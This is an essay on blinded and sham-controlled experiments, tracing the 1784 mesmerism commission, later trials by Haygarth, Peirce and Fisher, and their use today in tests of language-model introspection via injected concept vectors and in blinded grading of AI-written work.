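Yet Mesmer had proposed a trial that would have avoided much of this difficulty. Deslon, then still his ally, presented the plan to the Faculty of Medicine in September 1780 (Donaldson has translated it). Mesmer and the Faculty would choose twenty-four patients with any non-venereal disease and draw lots to divide them into two groups of twelve. Mesmer would treat one group and the other would get ordinary medicine. The parties would agree beforehand on the length of treatment and how to examine the patients. The Faculty's commissioners, Mesmer and government representatives from outside medicine would all sign a report on each patient's condition.

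The Faculty rejected the plan and threatened to expel Deslon unless he gave up Mesmer's teachings within a year. By 1781 Mesmer wanted officials only to verify cures he had already performed. He wrote that courts hang a thief on evidence of past thefts and do not require him to steal again.

The 1780 plan was better in one respect than anything the commission did. Some patients in both groups would recover unaided, so only the difference between the groups would count, and drawing lots would keep Mesmer from choosing the mildest cases. The plan still had serious weaknesses, including the small number of patients. Suppose nine of Mesmer's twelve patients and six of the other twelve had recovered. Even if neither treatment made any difference, the draw alone would give Mesmer a lead at least that large about one time in five.

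The patients would also have known who was treating them. If Mesmer's group had done better, nobody could have told whether the cause was the fluid, hope, or the avoidance of eighteenth-century bleeding and purging. The trial would have measured whether patients were better off in Mesmer's care, but it would have revealed almost nothing about the fluid. The commission's trials could test the fluid but not the overall value of his care.

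The commissioners thought that testing whether the fluid existed would also settle whether it was useful, since a fluid that does not exist cannot be useful. That reasoning holds for the fluid, but the treatment could still have been useful because it also included attention, touch, music, company and hope.

### Imagination as a medicine

Deslon had seen this gap years earlier. He wrote in 1780 that even if Mesmer's only secret was a way of using the imagination to heal, it would still be valuable, and he asked why physicians should not adopt it. On 19 June 1784, at Franklin's house, he told the commissioners that imagination played the largest part in the effects of magnetism, and that the new agent might be imagination alone. He maintained that many of his patients had recovered or greatly improved, and he invited the commissioners to study how this worked in his practice. He published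 a reply to both commissions, *Observations sur les deux rapports de MM. les commissaires*, in 1784.

The commissioners had little doubt that imagination often helps the sick recover, and they quoted a saying that faith saves people in medicine as it does in religion. But they objected to the violence of the crises. They thought a physician might provoke such a shock once, in a desperate case, as he might use a poison, whereas Deslon's patients had convulsions daily. The commissioners feared that the fits would become a habit, spread through towns and even pass to the patients' children.

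Some of these fears were reasonable, especially for patients who coughed up blood. But the commission ran no experiment on harm. It seems to have applied a double standard, because it refused to infer benefit from what happened to patients over time but inferred lasting damage from general medical reasoning.

The blindfold trials cannot answer Deslon's main point. A sham treatment arouses the same belief as the real one, so any benefit from belief cancels out when the two are compared. This makes the trials a good test of the fluid but useless for measuring the value of belief. To measure that, physicians would have to give the ritual to some patients and not to others, then compare recoveries. The trials also used convulsions as their outcome, and a treatment's ability to cause them is no evidence that it can cure a fever.

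The results do limit what Deslon could reasonably go on teaching. If imagination produces the effects, the poles and magnetised trees matter only because they stimulate it, and a physician who sells lessons in directing a fluid is selling something false. But patients may benefit only while they believe the false account.

At least one commissioner, Bailly, found the subject interesting in its own right. In an address to the Academy of Sciences, he described the findings on imagination and imitation as facts for a new science of how the mind influences the body. Donaldson considers the address a forerunner of experimental psychology and uses it to answer critics who think the commissioners cared only about discrediting the magnetisers.

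### Weak points in the design

The commissioners chose the order of their trials, and the order matters most for Mademoiselle B. She had half an hour of secret treatment, followed immediately by open treatment. A magnetiser could say that the fluid built up in her during the secret treatment and took effect only after the physician came into the room. By the commissioners' account, crises at the public tub mostly took at least two hours to begin, so such a delay was not absurd. Her three-minute crisis at Passy counts against this explanation, but only if that crisis had the same cause. The commissioners could have answered the objection by bringing her back on several days and tossing a coin each time to decide whether anyone would sit behind the paper.

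The boy in the orchard collapsed before he reached the magnetised tree, so his trial can't compare treated and untreated trees. The order of the trees would have mattered here too, because he got worse as the trial went on. If he had lasted a little longer and the magnetised tree had come fifth, he might have fainted there and seemed to have found it.

The secret treatments also changed more than the subjects' beliefs, because the subjects were occupied with something else. Mademoiselle B. was chatting about linen, and Dame P. was having her eyes examined. Jussieu describes similar cases from Deslon's treatment rooms. He magnetised a man who was subject to crises while they talked about other things, and the man felt only warmth. A woman who usually responded to him felt only slight heat while looking after her convulsing husband, even though some of the commissioners were also magnetising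 her from behind.

A supporter of mesmerism could conclude that distraction blocks the fluid. The commissioners had already argued, when they tested themselves, that a real physical cause should get a person's attention even when they are thinking of something else. That argument is fair for a cause that is supposed to produce convulsions, but weaker for one that produces faint warmth.

Their leading questions are easy to defend in the pretended treatments, where the aim was to make subjects believe, but they make it harder to compare conditions, because a questioner who knows the condition may press harder in one than in another. Nearly everyone running the trials knew the condition, and most already suspected that imagination was the cause. Kaptchuk (2011) notes at the outset of *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases* that people can mislead themselves into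 seeing something that is not there. They can also give away an answer without meaning to, as questioners did in the early 1900s with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The crisis gave some protection against observers misleading themselves, since two commissioners heard Dame P.'s through a closed door, but none against their unintentionally cueing the subject.

Only three people had crises in the commission's own sham treatments, and Deslon had picked them for their sensitivity. That suited a test of his claim, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many of his other patients had crises from imagination alone. The physicians ran further trials but did not count them, so those trials cannot improve the estimate.

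### The second commission and Jussieu's dissent

The second commission, from the Société Royale de Médecine (Royal Society of Medicine), also rejected animal magnetism. This second rejection strengthens the case against animal magnetism, but less than it appears to. Both commissions examined Deslon's practice, and Donaldson judges that the second ran fewer experiments, with weaker controls.

Jussieu refused to sign his colleagues' report and published his own. He thought the government needed a methodical account of many varied facts, and that his colleagues had based their verdict on a few isolated ones. He spent considerable time in Deslon's treatment rooms and often magnetised patients himself. He accepted the need to rule out imagination. He wrote that a decisive experiment should avoid rubbing and strong pressure, and use people who did not know that anyone was acting on them. If that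 was not possible, it should use children, people who had lost their reason, or even animals.

He sorted his observations into four classes: effects whose cause he could not determine, failures, effects of imagination, and effects that seemed to require some other agent. Much of what he reported helped the commissioners' case. A young epileptic woman without the use of her reason felt nothing in an hour of treatment, and five patients whom a colleague had been treating with electricity also felt nothing. Another patient regularly coughed up phlegm after her crises, but stopped when Deslon left the room. A different physician's touch could not make the coughing resume, but it resumed almost at once when Deslon returned.

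Other observations seemed to favour a physical cause. When Jussieu moved his finger upward in front of certain sensitive people, they felt a heaviness in the chest and head, and a downward movement relieved it. He produced these changes in one subject three times in a row within a few minutes. In another session he made three men sweat, one after the other, within an hour. He eventually attributed the unexplained effects to animal heat passing between bodies, and did not endorse Mesmer's universal fluid.

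Jussieu was right that a handful of trials cannot settle every claim about magnetism. He concluded that the fluid, if it existed, had no perceptible effect on most people, sick or healthy. A few failed trials cannot refute a claim that limited, so more observations were needed. But most of his own observations were of the wrong kind. He does not report covering the eyes of the people who responded to his finger, so they could have seen which way it moved. A few dozen upward and downward passes, in an order fixed by lot and with the subject blindfolded, would have tested the claim better than months of observation in the treatment rooms.

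### Sham relics before 1784, and the later tests

Sham tests were in use long before 1784. In 1599 Henri IV of France sent a medical commission to examine Marthe Brossier, a young woman said to be possessed by demons. During public exorcisms, her supposed demons had declared that all Protestants belonged to Satan, a dangerous claim in a country divided by religious war. *Heresy, witchcraft, Jean Gerson, scepticism and the use of placebo controls* (Kirakosian, Möllenbrink, Zamore and colleagues, 2023) describes how the physicians compared her reactions in private to real and sham holy objects. A sham could be ordinary water in a holy-water bottle or an unconsecrated wafer from the box for consecrated ones. After forty days the physicians decided that she was not possessed, because she reacted to the real and sham objects alike.

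Kirakosian and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Jean Gerson, a fifteenth-century chancellor of the University of Paris, who pointed out that consecrated and unconsecrated wafers look the same. They doubt the commissioners of 1784 had read Gerson, but believe the commissioners knew the history of such trick trials well. If so, the claim that the commission ran the first blind comparison is true only for medical treatments, and only if exorcism does not count as a medical treatment.

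Later experimenters took a century and a half to supply what the 1784 trials lacked. The commissioners had needed blindfolds and closed doors because they had no convincing imitation of a magnetiser. John Haygarth had a sham that patients could see and feel, a set of wooden rods that imitated metal "tractors". In 1799 he and a colleague tried the wooden rods on five patients with chronic rheumatism in Bath, and four reported relief. The metal rods did about as well the next day. Haygarth also measured relief from pain, which is closer to what patients care about than a convulsion. But he knew which rods were which, and every patient got the wooden ones first.

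A group of citizens in Nuremberg removed both defects in 1835. A local homeopath had declared that even healthy people would very probably notice something unusual after taking extremely diluted salt. The organisers numbered a hundred vials, shuffled them and divided them into two lots. They filled one lot with the diluted salt and the other with distilled snow water, and kept the list of contents sealed. Neither the people who handed out the vials nor those who drank from them knew what was inside. Of the fifty participants who reported back, only eight had noticed anything unusual, and three of them had drunk the snow water. As in 1784, the claim was so strong that a fairly small trial was enough to cast serious doubt on it.

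In the 1880s, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested for a much fainter effect: whether people can detect differences in pressure too small to be conscious of. One of them changed the weight pressing on the other's finger, and a shuffled pack of cards determined the order of the changes. The subject had to choose between heavier and lighter every time. When he felt that he was purely guessing, he was still right about three times in five.

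Mademoiselle B.'s half hour behind the paper could not have revealed an effect like that. She told the commissioners that she felt very well, and Peirce and Jastrow's subjects would have told them that they felt no difference. Finding such a small effect takes forced choices. It also takes many trials, because someone guessing between two options will get at least six answers out of ten right 38 per cent of the time.

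The statistician Ronald Fisher explained in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) why the shuffled cards matter. His example was a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and asking her to pick out the four where the milk went in first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser would pick the right four 1 time in 70.

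That figure is valid only if the order is random. An experimenter who chooses the order may fall into a pattern that the taster can guess, or may serve one kind of cup while the tea is hotter. Likewise, the orchard figures of 1 in 5 and 1 in 1,024 would be true probabilities only if the commissioners had drawn lots to decide which tree Deslon magnetised and in what order the boy embraced the trees.

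## Where the design carries over almost unchanged: can a model notice a change made inside it?

Several researchers have claimed that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can detect a "thought" that somebody has placed in its internal activity. This claim has almost the same form as Deslon's, in that an operator does something invisible and the subject reports an effect. The main difference is that only the subject's report is in doubt. The commissioners had to ask whether the fluid existed at all, but a researcher who changes a model's internal activity chooses every number in the change and can check that it was made.

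### Putting a "thought" into a model

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. These depend on the text so far, and the model computes its next word from them.

A concept tends to shift a model's activations in a consistent direction, which researchers can estimate by subtraction. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025 and released as a paper in January 2026 (Lindsey, 2026). He gave the model a request such as "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread. He made vectors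 for 50 words this way.

While the model is working on some other text, the researcher multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × vector

The text the model reads stays the same, but if the internal change is strong enough, the model starts talking about bread whatever the question was.

### Lindsey's experiment

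Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On treated trials, he injected the vector just before the question and kept it in place during the answer. Control trials, which had no injection, correspond to the untreated trees in Franklin's orchard. The model read the same words in both conditions, so it had no outside cue like the footsteps or tone of voice that could tip off a blindfolded person.

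Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It never claimed to detect anything in the 100 control trials.

The model missed most of the injections. It usually reported nothing when the vector was weak, and it became incoherent or absorbed in the concept when the vector was too strong. For example, after an injection of "dust", it remarked on a faint speck of dust.

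The 20% figure is slightly inflated, because it was the best result after Lindsey tried many layers and four strengths, with 50 trials of each combination. But luck is a poor explanation for the difference between treated and control trials. If injection made no difference and ten claims of detection fell at random among 50 treated and 100 control trials, all ten would land on treated trials about 1 time in 114,000. The comparison was also strict, because a treated trial counted only if the model named the right concept, while any claim of detection on a control trial would have counted against the model.

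### Hits, false alarms and d′

Psychologists who study perception describe results like these with two numbers. The hit rate is the share of treated trials in which the subject reports an effect. The false-alarm rate is the share of sham trials in which the subject reports one. The boy in the orchard gave a false alarm at every tree he embraced.

A hit rate alone doesn't show that a subject can detect anything, because a subject who always answers yes has a hit rate of 100%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. One version had only learned to predict text. It claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and in 42.3% of trials without one. The other version, which had been further trained to act as an assistant, detected about 39% of injections and had no false alarms.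 The hit rates were almost the same, but only the assistant version could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one.

To combine the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, researchers use d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the area under the curve lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.2) is −0.84 and z(0.01) is −2.33.

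The formula assumes that each trial produces internal evidence whose strength follows a bell curve, and that the subject says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Treatment shifts the whole curve upward, and d′ is the size of that shift. A subject who is more willing to say yes has a lower threshold, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. Nobody has shown that evidence inside a language model follows a bell curve, so d′ is best read as a convenient summary.

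A hypothetical model with 20% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of −0.84 − (−2.33) = 1.49. If a more encouraging prompt raised its false alarms to 20%, the same sensitivity would produce 74% hits. Anyone who saw only the hit rates would think the model had become much better at noticing changes.

Lindsey's study includes a similar trap. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection, about twice the success rate in the main experiment. But it also answered yes in 20% of trials without one, which makes d′ only 0.64.

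A record of no false alarms creates a different problem, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a false alarm and one extra trial to the control results. With 20% hits, a clean record over 100 control trials gives a d′ of 1.74, while a clean record over 30 gives only 1.30. This difference is reasonable because 30 clean trials are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of more than 9%, and 100 are compatible with one of about 3%.

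### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found substantial detection in both, with no false alarms. But they ran 61,575 treated trials on Qwen and only 30 control trials, an odd split, since a control trial takes no more work than a treated one.

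Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". When they simply asked about an injection, adding one hardly changed that probability. When they first had the model read a document that explained how a model might have access to its own earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's study, the hit rate rose to 39.9%.

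| Model | Source | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | About 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, assistant version | Macar and colleagues | About 39% | 0% |
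| Gemma 3 27B, text prediction only | Macar and colleagues | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with the document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | About 73% | 97% |

Llama 3.3 has the highest hit rate in the table but the worst performance. (Its hit rate is calculated from the reported accuracy of 37.9%, which averages the hits with the correct denials.) The document that helped Qwen made Llama answer yes on nearly every trial, and Llama did much better without it. This resembles the expectation effects of 1784. A researcher who had tried the document only on treated trials would have mistaken Llama's tendency to answer yes for sensitivity.

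### An injection that makes the model say yes

Control trials with no vector can identify a model that always answers "yes", but not one that answers "yes" because any injection disrupts its processing. An added vector might push the model towards "yes" or make it less sure of "no", whatever the question. The model would then have many hits and no false alarms without detecting the vector.

Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not answer yes more often. This is reassuring, but the questions may be too easy, because injection could leave answers about plain facts unchanged and still affect answers to a strange question about the model's own activity. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of this. Injection moved answers to plain factual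 questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but moved answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked Qwen about things that were not happening, using the same format as the real question. They told it that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, or that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind, and then asked whether this was happening. At one of the settings where detection seemed most genuine, Qwen answered yes to the hands question in 29% of trials with an injection and to the cow question in 16.3%. Without an injection, it never answered yes to the cow question.

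Detection rates for injected thoughts at comparable settings ranged from about 30% to 60%, so the bias does not account for all of the result, though it does make it less impressive. At a detection rate of 50%, d′ is about 1.0 if the false-alarm rate is the 16.3% for the cow, and about 0.55 if it is the 29% for hands.

Another of their controls shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. They asked an injected model whether a different model had received a thought, though it had no information about the other model. At many layers it answered yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At other layers it answered yes much less often, and in an early version of their paper they treated this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that the question about the other model was much longer, and that equally long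 questions about the model itself also got few yes answers.

In smaller models, apparent detection may come entirely from the bias towards "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared how much injection raised the model's score for "yes" over "no" on the introspection question and on a factual question whose answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the general shift towards "yes" explained the entire effect on the introspection question.

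A forced choice avoids the problem, as it did in Peirce and Jastrow's experiments with weights, because a general push towards "yes" cannot help the subject choose between two alternatives. Macar and colleagues describe two relevant findings by a researcher named Godet. In Mistral-22B, injection increased the model's tendency to answer "yes" about as much for absurd questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, as for the introspection question. But on a task without yes-or-no answers, a model still detected injections at better than chance.

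### A concept that leaks into the text

The injected vector also makes the model more likely to write about the concept, and the model can then identify the concept by reading its own words. In one of Lindsey's trials, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said that someone had injected amphitheaters. A human reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey excludes such cases by requiring the model to say it detects an injection before it mentions the concept.

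The rule cannot show how the model found the right name after saying yes. If the vector is still pushing it towards "bread", that is the most likely next word whether or not the model has recognised anything. Lederman and Mahowald found good evidence that detection and naming are separate. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and right ones often came much later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept far less often. Lindsey's requirement of a correct name therefore adds less support than it seems to.

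Pearson-Vogel and colleagues closed the leak more thoroughly by injecting the concept only while the model processed an opening exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked their question. The transcript was identical with and without the injection, so the only trace of the concept was in the stored results of the model's earlier processing. The 39.9% hit rate comes from this design, so it is the best evidence that the information reaches the model's answers by an internal route.

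### Nothing, noise or a misleading prompt

If the control is no vector, the treated condition differs from it in two ways, since the model has been disturbed and the disturbance has a meaning. A random vector of the same size keeps the disturbance but removes the meaning. The proper sham depends on the claim being tested. A yes to a random vector is a hit if the claim is that the model notices being disturbed, but a false alarm if the claim is that it notices a concept.

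Random vectors have had little effect. In Lindsey's tests, Opus 4.1 detected none until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in his main experiment, and then it detected only 9 in 100. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues matched the sizes of random and concept vectors exactly. Averaged over 16 prompts, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points and concept vectors raised it by 21.1. So the size of a vector does not by itself explain the answers. But vectors of equal size may not disturb the model equally, because later layers may respond weakly to a random direction. Choosing a sham for an AI system is therefore a problem even in this simple case.

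In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. A model that specifically detects injections should be able to tell such a prompt from a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both passed the ordinary test, often called the misleading prompt an injection, partly because the question offered only "injection" or "nothing" as answers. But when the researchers added an option for interference through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nobody had interfered.

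Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything unusual. They also note that a simple rule could detect injections by checking whether the activations had grown too large, which would not count as introspection. Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, found a more elaborate mechanism in Gemma. Some of its internal features normally promote the answer "no", and an injection suppresses them through many other features in earlier layers. When the researchers reset the "no" features to their undisturbed values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This mechanism could still be responding to unusual activity in general. There is good evidence that some models can detect a disturbance, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise it as a thought that someone put there.

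### Why the old design fits

The design works here because the claim has a clear outcome. The model either says it detects a thought or doesn't, so nobody has to judge how good the answer is. Graders still have to decide how to treat incoherent answers. Lederman and Mahowald left these out of their detection rates, and strong injections produced many of them, so some of their rates describe only the trials in which the model answered coherently.

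The claim can also be tested against a true sham. A researcher can leave out the vector and keep the prompt identical, whereas the commissioners had to keep Mademoiselle B. talking about linen so she would not suspect anything.

Finally, researchers can repeat the trial as often as they like. Each run starts with no memory of the last, so an earlier treatment can't build up and take effect later. But sixty thousand trials on Qwen are still trials on one subject, and the document that made one model sensitive made another answer yes to almost everything.

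## The blind: hiding from graders who made the work

When people grade a model's essay or spreadsheet, the grader has to be blinded instead of the subject. In 1784 the patient was both the subject of the trial and the source of its result, because the commissioners recorded her convulsions. When a model writes an essay, the result comes from the grader, and what the grader believes about the author can change it.

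The commissioners' blindfold let in no light. A grader has to read the work, though, and the work may contain clues to its author. Taking the name off the page is therefore only a start. The tester also has to find out how many graders recognised the author anyway, and how much that swayed them. (People who work with an AI assistant know that they have it, so a test of the help it gives needs a sham assistant instead.)

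### What a label does to a verdict

To measure label effects, Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used thirty exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a French book that tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in ninety-nine styles. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a plain version of the story and a short instruction for each style, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. They kept whatever GPT-4 wrote, except for introductory remarks.

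The graders were 556 people, who each compared five pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the named style. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

- In the blind condition, the passages were called A and B, and nothing in the task mentioned AI.
- In the correctly labelled condition, one passage carried the label "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".
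- In the reversed condition, the researchers swapped the two labels.

Thirteen language models also did the task, three times for each comparison. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

| Condition | Label on GPT-4's passage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correctly labelled | AI | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | Human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

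Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage a little more often than Queneau's. Correct labels removed that preference and reversed labels increased it. The two labelled groups read the same passages, so the labels caused the 13.7-percentage-point difference between them. Among the models, the difference was 34.3 points. The correctly labelled test alone would have suggested that the models preferred Queneau by 70 to 30, but they had no preference without labels.

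People also decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds compared with 116. They may have used the label as a shortcut, but the faster times alone don't prove this. The margin of error on each human rate is about three points, which is probably slightly too small because it appears to treat each person's five choices as independent.

### Reversed labels as a sham

Outside an experiment, a text comes with its true label, just as patients at Deslon's tub both received the treatment and believed they were receiving it. The commissioners separated treatment from belief by persuading untreated patients that someone was magnetising them. Reversed labels similarly give the grader a false belief while leaving the text unchanged. Like the pretended treatments, they work only if people believe them, which is one reason each participant saw only one condition.

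Reversed labels also make it possible to estimate the blind result from labelled tests. Suppose that graders choose the AI text at a rate *q* when they see no labels, and that labels shift the rate by *d* points towards whichever text is called human. Then:

rate with correct labels = *q* − *d*

rate with reversed labels = *q* + *d*

The average of the two is *q*, and half the difference is *d*. For people, the average is 54.7%, close to the 55.3% in the blind condition, and *d* is about 6.9 points. This is useful when a blind is impossible, for example because every reader recognises the machine's style, since the tester may still be able to balance the graders' beliefs.

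For the models the average is 47.0%, compared with 49.4% in the blind condition. That gap could be chance, but a second study by Haverals and Martin found a similar one. Fourteen models judged passages that all fourteen had written, in 17,596 comparisons. They chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with reversed ones. The two labelled results average 52.8%. In both studies, and for people as well, the correct label lowered the AI text's share more than the false label raised it. Perhaps a false label is less convincing when it clashes with what the grader reads. The simple formula is therefore an approximation, though here it was off by at most two and a half points.

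In 1784, the crises depended on belief, and the treatment made no difference. In this experiment, the label influenced people somewhat more than the text did. Across the two labelled conditions, they chose the passage labelled as human-written 56.9% of the time and the passage GPT-4 had written 54.7% of the time. But these figures are averages over thirty styles, so strong preferences between the texts in particular styles may have cancelled out.

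### Models as graders

Developers often use models as graders because they are fast and cheap. In this experiment, the labels biased all thirteen models more than they biased the human group, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, showed the largest shift. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people, but they did not test that explanation. They ran the experiment in the spring of 2025, so the results don't show how large the effect is in current models.

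The original labels gave Queneau an advantage because they compared a famous author with a product name. The researchers therefore ran the models again with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and once more with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The bias was about the same size each time. They did not repeat these checks with people, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for Queneau rather than distrust of AI.

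Asking graders for reasons didn't remove the effect of labels in the second study. The models explained each choice, and the researchers compared each model's responses to the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. In 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons, the model changed its choice, and its reasons nearly always changed to match. One model wrote that Wright's version of the story in Cockney, a London dialect, showed a "deep commitment" to the accent when it was labeled as human. Another called it "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI. The share of models that chose GPT-4's Cockney version rose from 23.1% to 89.7% when the labels changed, while the share of people who chose it rose by 11.6 percentage points.

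When a model appealed to clarity under both labellings, it switched sides in only 9.0% of cases, compared with about 30% when it appealed to how well a passage followed the rules of the exercise. This is surprising, because rules are easier to check than clarity. One exercise was to write a lipogram, in this case a text without the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them, yet one model praised it for omitting the letter. The models chose this attempt 28.9% of the time with the correct label and 63.9% of the time when they thought a human had written it.

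People did not make that mistake. They chose the faulty lipogram 38.7% of the time with the correct label and 18.2% of the time with the human label. The two groups had 31 and 33 people, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them more forgiving. Graders who can count the mistakes themselves rely less on a label. Removing every trace of the source matters more when a developer uses models as graders than when the graders are people, and asking the models for an explanation is no substitute.

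### GDPval: experts and unlabelled work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known blinded test of AI on professional work. Its 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a document or building a spreadsheet, come from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished version of each. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

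For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, experts in the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result, so every model had nine comparisons per task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the professional's version 47.6% of the time.

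Two experts agreed 71% of the time. Blinding removes disagreement caused by beliefs about who did the work, but experts can still differ about what good work is. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time, but the researchers still recommend human experts.

In a footnote, Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that style may have helped the experts identify the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The researchers had removed model names from the files but left style and content alone because they wanted to grade what the models had produced. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the experts as ranking the work "without knowing which is which", but the footnote supports only the weaker claim that nobody told them.

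Scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists that model at 84.9% wins or ties and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%. Imperfect blinding probably doesn't explain the rise. GPT-5.5's score is 37 points above the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved in the original study, while swapping both labels moved people's choices by only 13.7 points in the Queneau experiment. The comparison is rough because literary style and office work differ. But if experts are as biased against AI as those readers were, recognising the machine's work would have lowered its score.

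More recent results often compare models with one another instead of with professionals. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores on GDPval-AA, which the testing company Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's tasks, and gives no GDPval win rate against people. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, which on the usual Elo scale means Sol's work would win about 81% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866, though on a later version of the test.

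The original benchmark is still in use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reported in December that business use of frontier models had grown faster where GDPval scores had improved more. But an Elo rating among models cannot show how any of them compares with a professional. For such a rating, the blind must instead hide which company's model did the work, and the habits in OpenAI's footnote are clues to that.

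### How well readers recognise AI text

Most people are bad at telling whether a person or a machine wrote something. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. People were best with voices and worst with text. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than chance. In one, Hungarian readers correctly judged 66% of stories. Across studies of application statements, essays and academic manuscripts, accuracy averaged 58%.

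Expertise in the subject often made little difference. Experienced surgeons who reviewed full-length manuscripts in their own field identified the author 54% of the time. Readers on a medical school's admissions committee did so for 56% of personal statements. Twenty university language instructors were right about translations only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The review probably makes readers look slightly worse at recognising AI-written text than they are. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each result from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. Two people who rate applications to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written statements 97% and 99% of the time, but this method doesn't count their results as clearly better than chance because there were only two of them. Their results show that some readers can recognise AI-written statements,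 but not how many can.

In a small study from the review, women who knew that their partner in a text conversation might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. The study had only 21 participants, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the result supports Haverals and Martin's decision to keep any mention of AI out of their blind condition, because a grader who has been told that one of two reports comes from a machine has a reason to look for clues.

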